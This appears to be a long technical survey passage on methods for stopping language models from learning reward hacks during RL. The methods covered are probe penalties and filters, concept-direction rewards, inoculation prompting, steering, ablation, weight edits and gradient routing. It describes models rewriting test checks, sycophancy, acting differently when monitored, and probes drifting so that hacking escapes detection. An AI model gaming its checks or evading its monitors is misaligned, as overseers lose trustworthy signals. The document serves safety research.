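Changing the reward can make the hack's advantage negative. It also gives different rewards to the two failures, which the grader treated alike, and pushes the model harder away from the one with the higher feature score. Shrinking the advantage only weakens the push towards the hack, and it also weakens the push away from a failure with a high feature score. Dropping the hack rollout works like any other filter.

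When the model can't solve a problem and every rollout in the group fails, even a tiny penalty in the reward makes training reward only lower probe scores. Suppose four failures have probe scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Their advantages would all be zero without the penalty, but with it they are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These values are the same whether λ is 1 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ. The other two options leave the advantages at zero.

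### Penalties and filters based on a probe

*Steering RL Training* tested a probe in its coding environment, where a model can replace the function that checks its work. The probe was a logistic regression on the original model's activations. Its training examples included hacks written by models that had already learned this loophole or two similar ones. The researchers set the probe's threshold to flag about 5% of honest responses, and penalized the rollouts the probe flagged.

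None of the three runs with this penalty learned to hack. Each produced at most three successful hacks in about 51,000 rollouts, although the probe classified only 80% of rollouts correctly during training. Runs with the simulated 90% accurate monitor did worse, with an average hacking rate of 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of a hack, but say this needs more work.

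Overall accuracy is a poor basis for this comparison. The penalized runs contained so few hacks that nearly all of the probe's mistakes must have been false alarms, affecting about a fifth of the honest rollouts. The probe may have missed very few hacks, whereas the simulated monitor was designed to miss about one in ten. The difference between no failures in three runs and one failure in three could also easily be due to chance.

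Filtering with the probe failed in one run, where the probe's accuracy fell early. The probe later flagged more than half of the rollouts, which gave the hacks it missed more influence on each update.

Wong and colleagues later tested simple probe penalties with ten runs per condition. In most runs with a penalty, the model still learned to hack, and the models ended up solving slightly fewer problems than before training. Their probe was more elaborate, but its training examples came from other settings. That makes the test more realistic, since a developer may have no examples of an exploit that no model has found yet.

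They also trained a probe on responses from three unmonitored runs in the same environment. It prevented hacking when they repeated those three runs with a penalty, and suppressed hacking in seven runs that used the training data in a different order. The earlier probe's success may therefore have depended on training examples of the exploit.

Wong and colleagues also checked whether training had changed what the probe was reading. They gave the same response y to the trained model and the original model, and compared the probe's scores:

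$$\text{drift}(y)=s(h_{\text{trained}}(y))-s(h_{\text{original}}(y))$$

where h stands for a model's activations. A negative value means the trained model's activations look less like hacking to the probe, even though the text is identical. The average drift was −0.24 for the probe trained on other settings. For the probe trained on the exploit, it was zero in the three repeated runs but −0.32 in the seven new ones. A developer could therefore see little hacking while the probe was becoming less reliable.

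How the developer applies the probe also matters. Wong and colleagues compared a penalty proportional to the probe's score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and filtering. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking better but tended to produce more drift. With a proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs degenerated, meaning the share of correct responses fell below half its starting level. Groups in which every rollout fails may be part of the reason, because with a proportional penalty the model learns nothing from those groups except to lower the score.

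Filtering produced no drift, so Wong and colleagues recommend it over penalties when the monitor is a probe. Filtering didn't stop all hacking, because the probe missed some hacks from the start.

In the medical environment, where the model can earn reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, a simple probe penalty did not help. Filtering with a lower threshold and easier questions reduced sycophancy by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The same changes reduced invented facts in biographies by only 9 points. In the biography environment, the probe caught 68% of the bad examples in its own training data but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning.

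### A concept direction in the reward

A developer can also build a reading without any examples of hacks. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, did this with 80 pairs of sentences about matters other than programming. In one pair, a worker judged by the number of support tickets closed plans either to close them without fixing anything or to fix the underlying problem. Wu and Tang averaged the difference in activations at the last token over 60 of the pairs:

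$$d=\frac{1}{60}\sum_{j=1}^{60}\left(h_j^{+}-h_j^{-}\right)$$

where h⁺ comes from the sentence that takes the shortcut and h⁻ from the other. The resulting direction d ranked the sentences correctly in all 20 remaining pairs.

The direction d also transferred to programming. Each rollout's score is the inner product of its activations with d, and a rollout that hacked scored higher than one that didn't about 97% of the time. Directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance at separating the two. Wu and Tang built directions for deception and evaluation awareness in the same way, but their scores were less closely related to hacking.

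Their method, Advantage Modification, changes the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. It first standardizes the scores within each group:

$$z_i=\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\max(\sigma_s,\,0.1)}$$

where s̄ and σ_s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. It then reduces the reward of every rollout with a positive z_i in one of two ways:

$$r_i'=r_i-\alpha z_i\quad\text{(additive)},\qquad r_i'=r_i\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z_i}}\right)\quad\text{(multiplicative)}$$

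(Wu and Tang describe reading the score at the last token of the prompt, but this would give every rollout in a group the same score and so have no effect. Elsewhere they compute it from each rollout's own activations, which is presumably what the training used.)

They trained Phi-4-mini, with four billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B in an environment with the same kind of loophole and the same rewards as Wong and colleagues' coding environment. For comparison, they penalized rollouts flagged by Claude Haiku 4.5, which they asked only whether a rollout seemed to exploit the evaluator. They also tried steering at generation time, which removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes its rollouts. Each cell gives the result for Phi first and Llama second:

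| Training with the loophole | Hacking rate | LeetCode problems solved without access to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9%, 78.9% | 1.2%, 1.9% |
| Steering at generation time | 72.3%, 53.4% | 6.1%, 3.0% |
| Penalty from the judge | 31.6%, 23.6% | 8.1%, 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification, additive | 64.8%, 47.8% | 4.2%, 3.0% |
| Advantage Modification, multiplicative | 24.9%, 15.1% | 12.0%, 5.1% |

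The multiplicative version did best on both measures. It also cut the hacking rate from 79.0% to 18.1% for Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% for Qwen3-8B. Wu and Tang chose α = 2 using results on Phi, so the results on the other models are a fairer test. When models were trained without the loophole, the multiplicative version made almost no difference to the number of problems they solved.

Wu and Tang think the multiplicative version works better because it acts mainly on rollouts with high rewards. A more specific reason may be that it can lower the reward for a hack below the reward for an honest failure. Like other penalties, it has to do this on problems the model can't solve. For a hack with a z_i of 1 and α = 2, the additive version lowers the reward from 3.5 to 1.5, still above the 0.5 for an honest failure that compiles, while the multiplicative version lowers it to −1.62. With α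 = 1, the multiplicative version would lower it only to 0.94, which is also above 0.5, and Phi's hacking rate at that setting was 84.0%.

If nearly every rollout in a group is a hack, standardizing within the group lets hacks with below-average scores keep their full reward while the others lose theirs. Training therefore favours hacks with a weaker feature reading.

Wu and Tang say that steering and the judge both did worse because they act only at inference time. That could explain the steering result, because the trained model might depend on an intervention that is no longer present. But the explanation doesn't fit the judge, since its penalties also enter the training reward. The judge came fairly close to the best version, so these results are only modest evidence that reading activations is better than reading text.

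*Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* makes this point with a much smaller experiment. A half-billion-parameter model learned to copy a wrong answer from the prompt, which a faulty grader accepted. A probe distinguished hacks from honest answers almost perfectly, but so did a program that checked whether the model's answer matched the wrong one in the prompt. When the grader also required the model to show its steps, which ruled out copying the answer alone, the model learned to solve the problems instead. The experiment used single runs on one toy task, so it is weak evidence about larger models that can find less obvious exploits.

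### Rewarding a model for correcting false claims

Activations may be more useful when checking the text is difficult or expensive. A false date in a biography looks much like a true one, and a judge may need to search the web to tell them apart. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemma 3 12B to correct or retract false claims in its own long answers, using rewards that came mostly from probes.

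Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled claims in the model's answers and graded its attempts to correct them. Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire used these labels to train four probes on the original model's activations. One probe located factual claims in the answers, and a second estimated whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model had to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate context. The other two graded retractions and corrections. The reward was the score from the relevant probe multiplied by the original model's ratings of whether the response was legible and on topic.

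After 360 steps of reinforcement learning, the full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of this improvement did not come from a change in what the model writes unaided:

| Source of the improvement | Reduction in false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims by itself | 10 percentage points |
| Corrections inserted into an answer improve the rest of it | 35 points |
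| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims | 13 points |

The full system also generated 32 possible corrections for each flagged claim and used the reward probes to choose one. According to Goodfire's own summary, *Features as Rewards*, inserting corrections from the original model reduced later false claims by 24.9% without any reinforcement learning. The 10-point change in the model itself is therefore the most relevant result for a developer who wants to change what a model learns. That change doesn't seem to come from saying less, since the model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer after training and 63.6 before.

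Prasad and colleagues estimate that computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 using the probes, compared with $344,000 using Gemini with web search.

They also found that the activations contained information the model couldn't easily express. Using the probes to choose among 256 candidate corrections succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using the original model's written ratings. But Gemini both supplied the training labels and judged the final results, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes without the evaluation revealing them.

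### Whether training spoils the reading

The main objection to all these methods is that training on an internal reading can make the reading useless. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* calls such training an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique", and argues that optimization pressure on an interpretability method eventually degrades it. A model might keep the unwanted behaviour while the probe stops detecting it, which would leave the developer with one fewer way to notice the problem.

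The drift that Wong and colleagues measured supports this concern. By their account, the earlier paper *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) found that training against a probe can produce either an honest model or one that evades the monitor.

Prasad and colleagues found a better outcome. In a comparison from a single run, their reward probes selected corrections equally well after training whether they used the trained model's activations or the original's. The probe that detects false claims also kept working on the trained model. About 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it flagged 56% to 61% of all false claims. But the training reward never included that probe's score, so this shows only that a monitor kept working after the model was trained on related probes.

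Goodfire credits the result to running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, because the gradient then can't pass through them. But in ordinary GRPO, the reward only scales each rollout's term in the update, so no gradient passes through a reward probe even when it reads the model being trained. Wong and colleagues' probes read the model being trained, and drift still appeared.

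The frozen copy always gives the same text the same score, so the trained model can't earn more reward by changing its activations unless it also changes what it writes. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probe, as it could with a judge that reads text. The frozen copy also can't detect a belief that the trained model has acquired but not written down, such as a new belief about how the grader works, which a reading of the trained model's own activations could reveal.

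Wu and Tang give some evidence that concept directions can be stable. They extracted the shortcut direction again after reinforcement learning with and without the loophole, and both times it was almost identical to the original (cosine similarity of at least 0.99). But neither model was trained against the direction, so the result doesn't address the objection.

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Tom McGrath, the company's chief scientist, concedes that naive training against a probe makes the probe less effective without fixing the behaviour. He argues that training should avoid working against what the model learns from the data, and that a developer could use one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. The first suggestion suits the hallucination task, where the model could earn the reward by learning to make good corrections. It is harder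 to apply when the model exploits a problem it can't solve honestly.

Separate tools would help only if the others still worked after training against one. Wong and colleagues found that models trained against one judge also misled three others, but those judges read text, so the result may not carry over to probes. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, describes Goodfire's techniques as immature and probably unsuitable for frontier models today.

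## Altering activations while the model trains

If the reward includes a probe's reading, training can change the reading without changing the behaviour. A developer can avoid this by temporarily changing the model's activations instead of the reward, for example by adding a direction for reward hacking during training and removing it afterwards. The added direction already makes the model hack readily, so the weights need to change less to earn the same reward.

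### Why supplying a concept can keep it out of the weights

Bhalla and colleagues justify this idea with a result about reward maximization. Many training methods maximize the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the initial policy π₀:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0\right)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

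$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right)$$

because the objective equals −β KL(π‖π*) plus a constant, which is largest when π and π* are the same.

Suppose the reward is the sum of a part for the task, r_task, and a part for an unwanted concept, r_u. Suppose also that a temporary change multiplies the probability of each response by a factor g, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If training brings the changed model to π*, the weights by themselves must give

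$$\pi_\theta\propto \frac{\pi^*}{g}\propto \pi_0\,\exp\left(\frac{r_{\text{task}}+r_u}{\beta}-\log g\right)$$

If log g equals r_u/β, the unwanted part cancels, and removing the change leaves a policy that has learned only the task. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the concept.

The cancellation works only if the penalty compares the model with the original π₀. If the reference model also has the temporary change, π* gains a factor of g, which undoes the division by g, and the weights learn the unwanted concept in full. The argument also relies on the assumption that the concepts are independent, and it describes the end point of training, which real runs may not reach.

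GRPO runs often have no such penalty, but a model that can only hack or fail illustrates the same idea without one. Suppose it hacks 0.1% of the time at first, and training continues until it hacks 99% of the time with the change in place. If the change and the training each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of hacking, the results are:

| Hacking with the change, before training | Hacking without the change, after training |
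|---|---|
| 0.1% (the change has no effect) | 99% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The change therefore has to make the behaviour almost as common as training would. A weaker change gives only partial protection.

### Adding or removing a direction

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors*. It adds the vector of an unwanted trait to the activations h at a chosen layer during training:

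$$h'=h+\alpha v,\qquad v=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

The vector v is the difference between the average activations on text with the trait and the average on text without it, and α sets the strength. The developer removes the vector before using the model.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues (2025), instead removes the concept's directions during training. If V is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning those directions, then

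$$h'=h-VV^{\top}h,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}=\left(I-VV^{\top}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial h'}$$

where L is the loss and I is the identity matrix. The first equation prevents later layers from reading the concept along those directions. The second prevents training from pushing earlier layers to produce it there. Preventative steering has no such block, since adding a constant vector lets the gradient pass through.

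Ablation makes a concept harder to express during training, so "explaining away" describes it poorly. If the reward favours the concept, expressing it still increases the reward, and training may find another way to represent it. Ablation therefore depends on the chosen directions covering every representation of the concept that training could easily use.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods in nine supervised fine-tuning experiments on models from five families. Each dataset taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together. For example, one dataset contained reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. Training on it taught the model to answer in French, but can also cause emergent misalignment. On average, preventative steering achieved a better trade-off than ablation between learning the wanted trait and avoiding the unwanted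 one, but the confidence intervals were wide. The comparison may also favour steering, because the researchers reported the best of several steering vectors in the four experiments on emergent misalignment but seem to have tested only one version of ablation.

### Asking for the behaviour in the prompt

A prompt can also supply the unwanted concept, without access to the activations. In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and leaves the request out when using the model.

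Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this method with supervised fine-tuning on four kinds of flawed data. One dataset contained only programming solutions that returned the expected answer to a visible test. The researchers added requests to the training prompts for code that would pass this test but fail on other inputs. Qwen-2-7B then wrote more correct solutions and fewer hacks than it did after training without a request. With two of the four requests, it did better than before training, although every training example was a hack. They suggest that the model still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions. Unrelated instructions, such as to avoid C#, worked much less well.

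The other datasets taught the model to follow a false link between restaurant reviews and ratings, to agree with a user's mathematics, and to write toxic replies on Reddit. Inoculation prompting reduced the unwanted behaviour in all of them, but small differences in wording could matter. In the mathematics experiment, where the user was always right during training, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Training prompts that asked the model to praise the user reduced praise, but the model still agreed with wrong answers. A developer who asks for the wrong part of a behaviour may therefore suppress only that part.

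In a separate paper with the same main title, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) used a general prompt, telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". This almost completely prevented three narrow datasets from causing wider misconduct, known as emergent misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data. It also protected against subliminal learning and against backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt brings out hidden behaviour.

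Wichers and colleagues give a simple formula for when the method should work. Let T measure how strongly a model shows a trait, and let T* be the level that training reaches with the request in the prompt. Then

$$T_{\text{after}}^{\text{plain}}-T_{\text{before}}^{\text{plain}}=k\left(T^*-T_{\text{before}}^{\text{request}}\right)$$

where k is how much of the change learned with the request carries over to plain prompts. The more strongly a request elicits the trait before training, the less of it the model should learn. If the request elicits more than T*, the trait should become weaker than it was at the start.

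In four tests, the correlation between how strongly a request elicited the behaviour and how well it protected the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, none of the requests made Qwen-2-7B hack before training, so the formula predicts no more protection than from an ordinary prompt, but the requests did protect the model. The researchers note that this version of the model had not learned to follow instructions. It may have learned during training to hack only when the prompt asks for it, in which case k would be small.

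The formula also predicts that a request can keep the model from learning a wanted trait if it elicits that trait too. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, with a request for brevity. The model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training, and hardly any briefer than before. When the responses were both empathetic and playful, a request for playfulness kept the model from learning either trait. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the request had already elicited some empathy. The same problem could arise with steering vectors, since directions for related concepts may overlap.

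Inoculation prompting works poorly when the model can't or won't do what the prompt asks. Riché and colleagues included three such experiments, where the unwanted trait was writing in an unfamiliar cipher, hate speech that the model refused to produce, or sycophancy in a model without instruction training. Preventative steering worked in two of the three, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods.

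The request can also leave the behaviour available to anyone who uses a similar prompt. Riché and colleagues found that prompts that shared words with the training request, copied its structure or negated it could bring the suppressed trait back. Tests that use only ordinary prompts would miss this. Wichers and colleagues also found that two of six models became more likely to misbehave on request. Their early experiments suggest that protection weakens in longer training runs, perhaps because the model gradually stops interpreting the request as it originally did.

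### Four interventions on the same poisoned data

Bhalla and colleagues tested four methods by teaching Llama-3.1-8B five traits: talking about goblins, cheerfulness, conflict avoidance, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote responses to 5% of the prompts in a supervised fine-tuning dataset so that they showed the trait. They also replaced 5% of the preference data with pairs in which only the preferred response showed the trait. They poisoned the supervised data because a model that almost never shows a trait is unlikely to learn it from preferences alone. After poisoning, half of the model's responses to one set of test prompts mentioned goblins.

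They then tried to prevent preference optimization from reinforcing the trait. They used preventative steering, inoculation prompting, a reward reduced by the trait's score, and a filter that removed individual tokens associated with the trait. The steering vector came from separate examples with and without the trait. GPT-4.1 judged how often the resulting models showed each trait.

All four methods could reduce the traits substantially, but token filtering was less reliable for traits spread through a whole response. Removing tokens may work for the goblin trait, which shows in a few words, but cheerfulness and overconfidence depend on tone and on what the response claims. The researchers did not test removing whole responses, because they knew which pairs were poisoned and removing those would be the same as training on clean data.

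The ranking changed when the goal was to stop preference optimization from increasing formatting such as bold text, emoji and tables. Token filtering and changes to the reward gave the strongest and most consistent results, while generally preserving accuracy. This suggests a developer should choose a method partly by how localized the behaviour is. The results also varied considerably with the probe, SAE feature or other tool used to detect the formatting.

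These were preference-optimization experiments on a fixed dataset. In online reinforcement learning, a temporary change can also affect which responses the model generates.

### Changing the model while sampling, updating or both

A GRPO step uses the policy twice, to write the rollouts and then to compute the update. The developer can apply the change at either point or at both. The choice affects the ratio in GRPO's loss between each token's probability during the update and its probability when sampled:

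$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_{\text{update}}(o_t)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(o_t)}$$

where o_t is the token at position t. Ordinarily the ratio is 1 before the first update on a batch.

If the developer applies the change at both points, the ratio still starts at 1, but the model explores the unwanted behaviour more. In the model that can only hack or fail, the average GRPO update to the log-odds of hacking is proportional to √(p(1−p)), where p is the rate of hacking during sampling. Raising p from 0.1% to 50% makes the initial update towards hacking about 16 times larger. The update becomes small again only as p approaches 100%, because nearly all the rollouts in a group then earn the same reward.

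A weak temporary change could therefore do harm. In the earlier table, the model that the change made hack 50% of the time ended up hacking 9% of the time without it. If an ordinary run would have ended before the model discovered the exploit, the developer would have introduced hacking by making the change. A strong change avoids this but leaves few honest solutions to reinforce.

Applying the change only while sampling is worse if the change encourages the unwanted behaviour, because the model writes more hacks and the update then makes the unaltered model more likely to produce them. Changes that discourage hacking are better suited to sampling alone, though the exploit can still spread, as it did when Wu and Tang removed a shortcut direction during sampling.

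The developer can instead sample from the unchanged model and apply the change only during the update. Wichers and colleagues propose this for inoculation prompting, and recontextualization does it with a more permissive training prompt. The model then explores as usual, but the ratio no longer starts at 1.

Suppose the change raises the probability of a token that begins a hack from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of an honest alternative from 0.8 to 0.4. With the clipping limits that Ward and colleagues used for their larger model, 0.8 and 1.28, the first update treats the tokens as follows:

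| Token | Ratio | If the rollout beat its group's average | If the rollout fell below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins a hack | 3 | No push towards it | Push away from it, at triple weight |
| Honest alternative | 0.5 | Push towards it, at half weight | No push away from it |

Clipping therefore limits the hack but also weakens the reinforcement of honest solutions. A study would mislead readers if it attributed the whole effect to explaining away.

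A developer can restore a starting ratio of 1 by recalculating the sampled tokens' original probabilities with the change in place. But in the model that can only hack or fail, this removes the protection completely. The change shifts the log-odds by a constant, so it doesn't affect the difference between the gradients for hacking and failing, and GRPO's update depends only on that difference. Hacking would keep growing as in an ordinary run, because the unchanged model still writes the rollouts. In a real language model, the change would protect against hacking only if it altered the gradients in other ways, or if what the model learned with the change in place carried over only weakly to the model without it.

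Unlike GRPO, supervised fine-tuning has no below-average responses to push away from. If the change to the activations already makes a training response almost certain, the gradient of its log-probability is close to zero, and the model learns little from it. Success in supervised fine-tuning is therefore limited evidence that the method will work with GRPO.

### Results with GRPO

Ward and colleagues tested preventative steering and inoculation prompting on Qwen3-8B, using the arithmetic puzzles in which the model submits its own test function. They calculated the steering vector from rollouts with and without hacks and applied it at the layer where it caused the most hacking. Both methods reduced hacking on the puzzles but did not eliminate it.

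The trained models also hacked in two other programming environments, adapted from HumanEval and LeetCode, where they could again edit the tests. The hacking rates here are sums over the types of hack:

| Training on the puzzles | HumanEval: hacks, task score | LeetCode: hacks, task score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4%, 60.5% | 11.5%, 28.7% |
| No intervention | 29.2%, 44.6% | 62.9%, 19.5% |
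| Preventative steering | 18.0%, 36.3% | 42.6%, 19.0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0%, 61.1% | 24.8%, 26.3% |

Each intervention had only three runs, and the uncertainty on HumanEval is large enough that steering may not have reduced hacking there. On LeetCode, steering cut the share of responses that replaced the tests with ones that always pass from 19.2% to 1.7%. But the model still returned memorized answers to the visible tests 34.7% of the time, compared with 31.2% without an intervention. The puzzles don't allow this kind of hack, so the rollouts used to build the vector contained none. A vector built from known exploits may not reduce other exploits.

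Steering also didn't help preserve the model's programming ability, possibly because a model steered towards hacking writes too few honest solutions to learn from. Results from another version of the puzzle environment fit this explanation. Only half of its prompts allowed hacks, so the model could practise honest solutions on the other half. All the methods then reached about the same score on puzzles that didn't allow hacks, and inoculation prompting prevented hacking as well as the best method tested, which uses removable adapters.

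Inoculation prompting was less dependable in the LeetCode environment described earlier, where a model can replace the function that checks its work. In some GRPO runs, the model hacked little once the prompt was removed, but in others it learned the exploit almost completely. The prompt that best prevented hacking described the loophole explicitly, but it also reduced coding performance the most. A developer can write such a prompt only after discovering the loophole.

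The method has worked better against the wider misconduct that can follow from hacking. Riché and colleagues cite a 75% to 90% reduction in emergent misalignment when Anthropic used it in production reinforcement learning. This reduction is separate from the rate of hacking itself, since a model could keep using an exploit without becoming more malicious in general.

### Changes written into the weights

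A developer might instead edit a concept out of the weights permanently, before further training. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested whether such edits last. For a unit direction d and a weight matrix W whose output feeds into the model's activations, the edit is

$$W'=W-a\,d\,d^{\top}W$$

With a = 1, the matrix's output no longer has any component along d. A smaller positive a weakens the concept, and a negative a amplifies it.

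Glass and colleagues removed or weakened the direction for refusing harmful requests in five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In separate copies, they amplified a direction for brief answers. They then trained all the weights of each edited model, using either supervised fine-tuning or PPO with a reward model based on human preferences. The table gives averages over the five models:

| Measure | Original | After the edit | Edit, then fine-tuning | Edit, then PPO |
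|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 90% | 6% | 61% | 7% |
| Length of answers when asked to be brief, in tokens | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusal, although only about 0.1% of the training examples contained refusals. PPO undid only 2%. Answers also stayed short after PPO, and PPO alone doesn't explain this, because unedited models averaged 95.9 tokens after the same training. Some models differed greatly from the average. After fine-tuning, SOLAR-10.7B returned to its original behaviour on both measures, while the three Llama models still gave brief answers.

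The PPO result doesn't show that edits generally survive reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, and PPO ran for about 420 steps and fine-tuning for 1,024. PPO also put only weak pressure on the model to undo the edit. The reward model gave harmful answers low scores, but few prompts were harmful, and a model that rarely refuses gives PPO few refusals to reinforce. If a developer removed a direction for reward hacking and then trained on tasks that reward hacks, the pressure to restore the behaviour could be much stronger.

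When refusal returned, the edit remained almost intact. On average, training restored only 0.4% of what the edit had removed along the direction, and never more than 0.79%, so the models were refusing through a different mechanism. Concept ablation could fail in the same way, with the behaviour returning while the direction stays suppressed. A developer who checks only the edited direction could miss this, so the model's behaviour needs testing again after any further training.

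## Confining unwanted learning to removable parameters

Glass and colleagues' edits stayed in the weights, but refusal returned through a different mechanism. Gradient routing instead lets a developer choose before training which weights may learn an unwanted behaviour, and delete those weights afterwards. It keeps flagged examples in training, unlike a filter, and doesn't change their reward, unlike a penalty.

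### Routing gradients during pretraining

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. It changes how gradients pass backwards through a network without changing what the network computes. In the simplest version, they replace an activation a with

$$a'=m\,a+(1-m)\,\mathrm{stop}(a)$$

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The value of a′ is always equal to a. The number m depends on the training example and controls how much of the gradient gets through. With m = 1, the weights that produce a learn as usual. With m = 0, they learn nothing through a from that example.

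Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to remove what a small language model had learned from children's stories about forests and trees, which made up a fifth of its training data. They added neurons to the model, directed the updates from labelled forest stories towards those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When every forest story was labelled, filtering out those stories held up best against later retraining on forest stories. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, but the model also got worse at the other stories.

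The researchers attribute the result with missing labels to what they call absorption. Training on labelled stories creates features in the extra neurons that also help the model predict unlabelled forest stories. The model then makes smaller errors on the unlabelled stories, so training does less to create the same features elsewhere. An alternative design supports this explanation. Its removable neurons took no part in predicting unlabelled stories, and removal failed as soon as labels were missing.

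Cloud and colleagues also tried the method in reinforcement learning, with an agent that could walk to a diamond or a ghost on a small grid. The training process had access to the agent's choice in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which episodes were monitored. Under ordinary training, it learned to avoid ghosts in monitored episodes and to approach nearby ghosts in the others. Cloud and colleagues instead sent updates from the monitored episodes to separate diamond and ghost modules, then switched off the ghost module. With 5% of episodes monitored, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many monitored.

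In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version for pretraining data with labelling errors. In one experiment, they tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories. Text labelled as Spanish updated only a small removable part of the network. They switched that part off for some of the English text so that the model would learn to work without it. The remaining text trained the whole network.

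To measure how much Spanish the permanent weights still learned, they compared the model with ordinary models trained on varying amounts of Spanish. In one run, the permanent weights learned about as much from 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. This is a leakage of about 0.7%, whereas any data a filter misses has its full effect. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

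Shilov and colleagues then removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, where articles on other subjects also contain some biology. Their method removed more of this knowledge than filtering did, even when the filter also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their model took as many steps to relearn biology as a model trained with that stricter filter, and seven times as many as a model that had undergone a standard unlearning method. Their method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

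*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules, such as one for virology and another for cybersecurity, so a developer can switch off any combination. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its data. When labels were incomplete, switching off a module removed far more than filtering did.

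All the language models in these studies learned from fixed data. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training data, and a monitor tends to miss particular kinds of hacks rather than a random sample of them.

### GRAFT's training step

Ward and colleagues adapted gradient routing to this setting in a method they call GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). They freeze the original model and add two adapters of equal size to every layer. The developer keeps the retain adapter after training and deletes the forget adapter. If x is the input to a layer's feed-forward block, the block's output becomes

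$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)+g_R(x)+g_F(x)$$

where g_R and g_F are the outputs of the two adapters, which both start at zero. In Qwen3-8B, the adapters together add about 0.7% to the model's size.

At each step, the model writes rollouts with both adapters switched on, and the monitor flags some of them. The model also writes rollouts with only the retain adapter on, usually in a separate anchor environment that doesn't allow hacks. The updates are then

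$$\Delta\theta_R\propto\sum_{\text{unflagged}}A_i\nabla_{\theta_R}\log\pi_{R+F}(\tau_i)+\sum_{\text{anchor}}A_i\nabla_{\theta_R}\log\pi_R(\tau_i)$$

$$\Delta\theta_F\propto\sum_{\text{unflagged}}A_i\nabla_{\theta_F}\log\pi_{R+F}(\tau_i)+2\sum_{\text{flagged}}A_i\nabla_{\theta_F}\log\pi_{R+F}(\tau_i)$$

where π_{R+F} is the policy with both adapters on and π_R is the policy with only the retain adapter on. Unflagged rollouts therefore update both adapters, flagged rollouts update only the forget adapter, and anchor rollouts update only the retain adapter.

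GRAFT uses the modified group average described earlier, which leaves out flagged rollouts. In the earlier group of four, where one of the two successes was a flagged hack, this gives:

| Rollout | Advantage | Contribution to the retain adapter | Contribution to the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged hack | +1.33 | 0 | +2.67 |
| Honest success | +1.33 | +1.33 | +1.33 |
| Each failure | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |

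The contributions to the retain adapter sum to zero, so training doesn't push it away from the unflagged rollouts as a whole. The weight of 2 makes up for the flagged hack updating one adapter instead of two. Without it, the full model would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would start to act like a penalty. (Adam-type optimizers rescale updates in a way that would partly cancel these weights, so Ward and colleagues also modified the optimizer.)

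Training includes anchor rollouts because the developer will use the model without the forget adapter. Without these rollouts, the retain adapter would always learn alongside the forget adapter and might come to depend on it.

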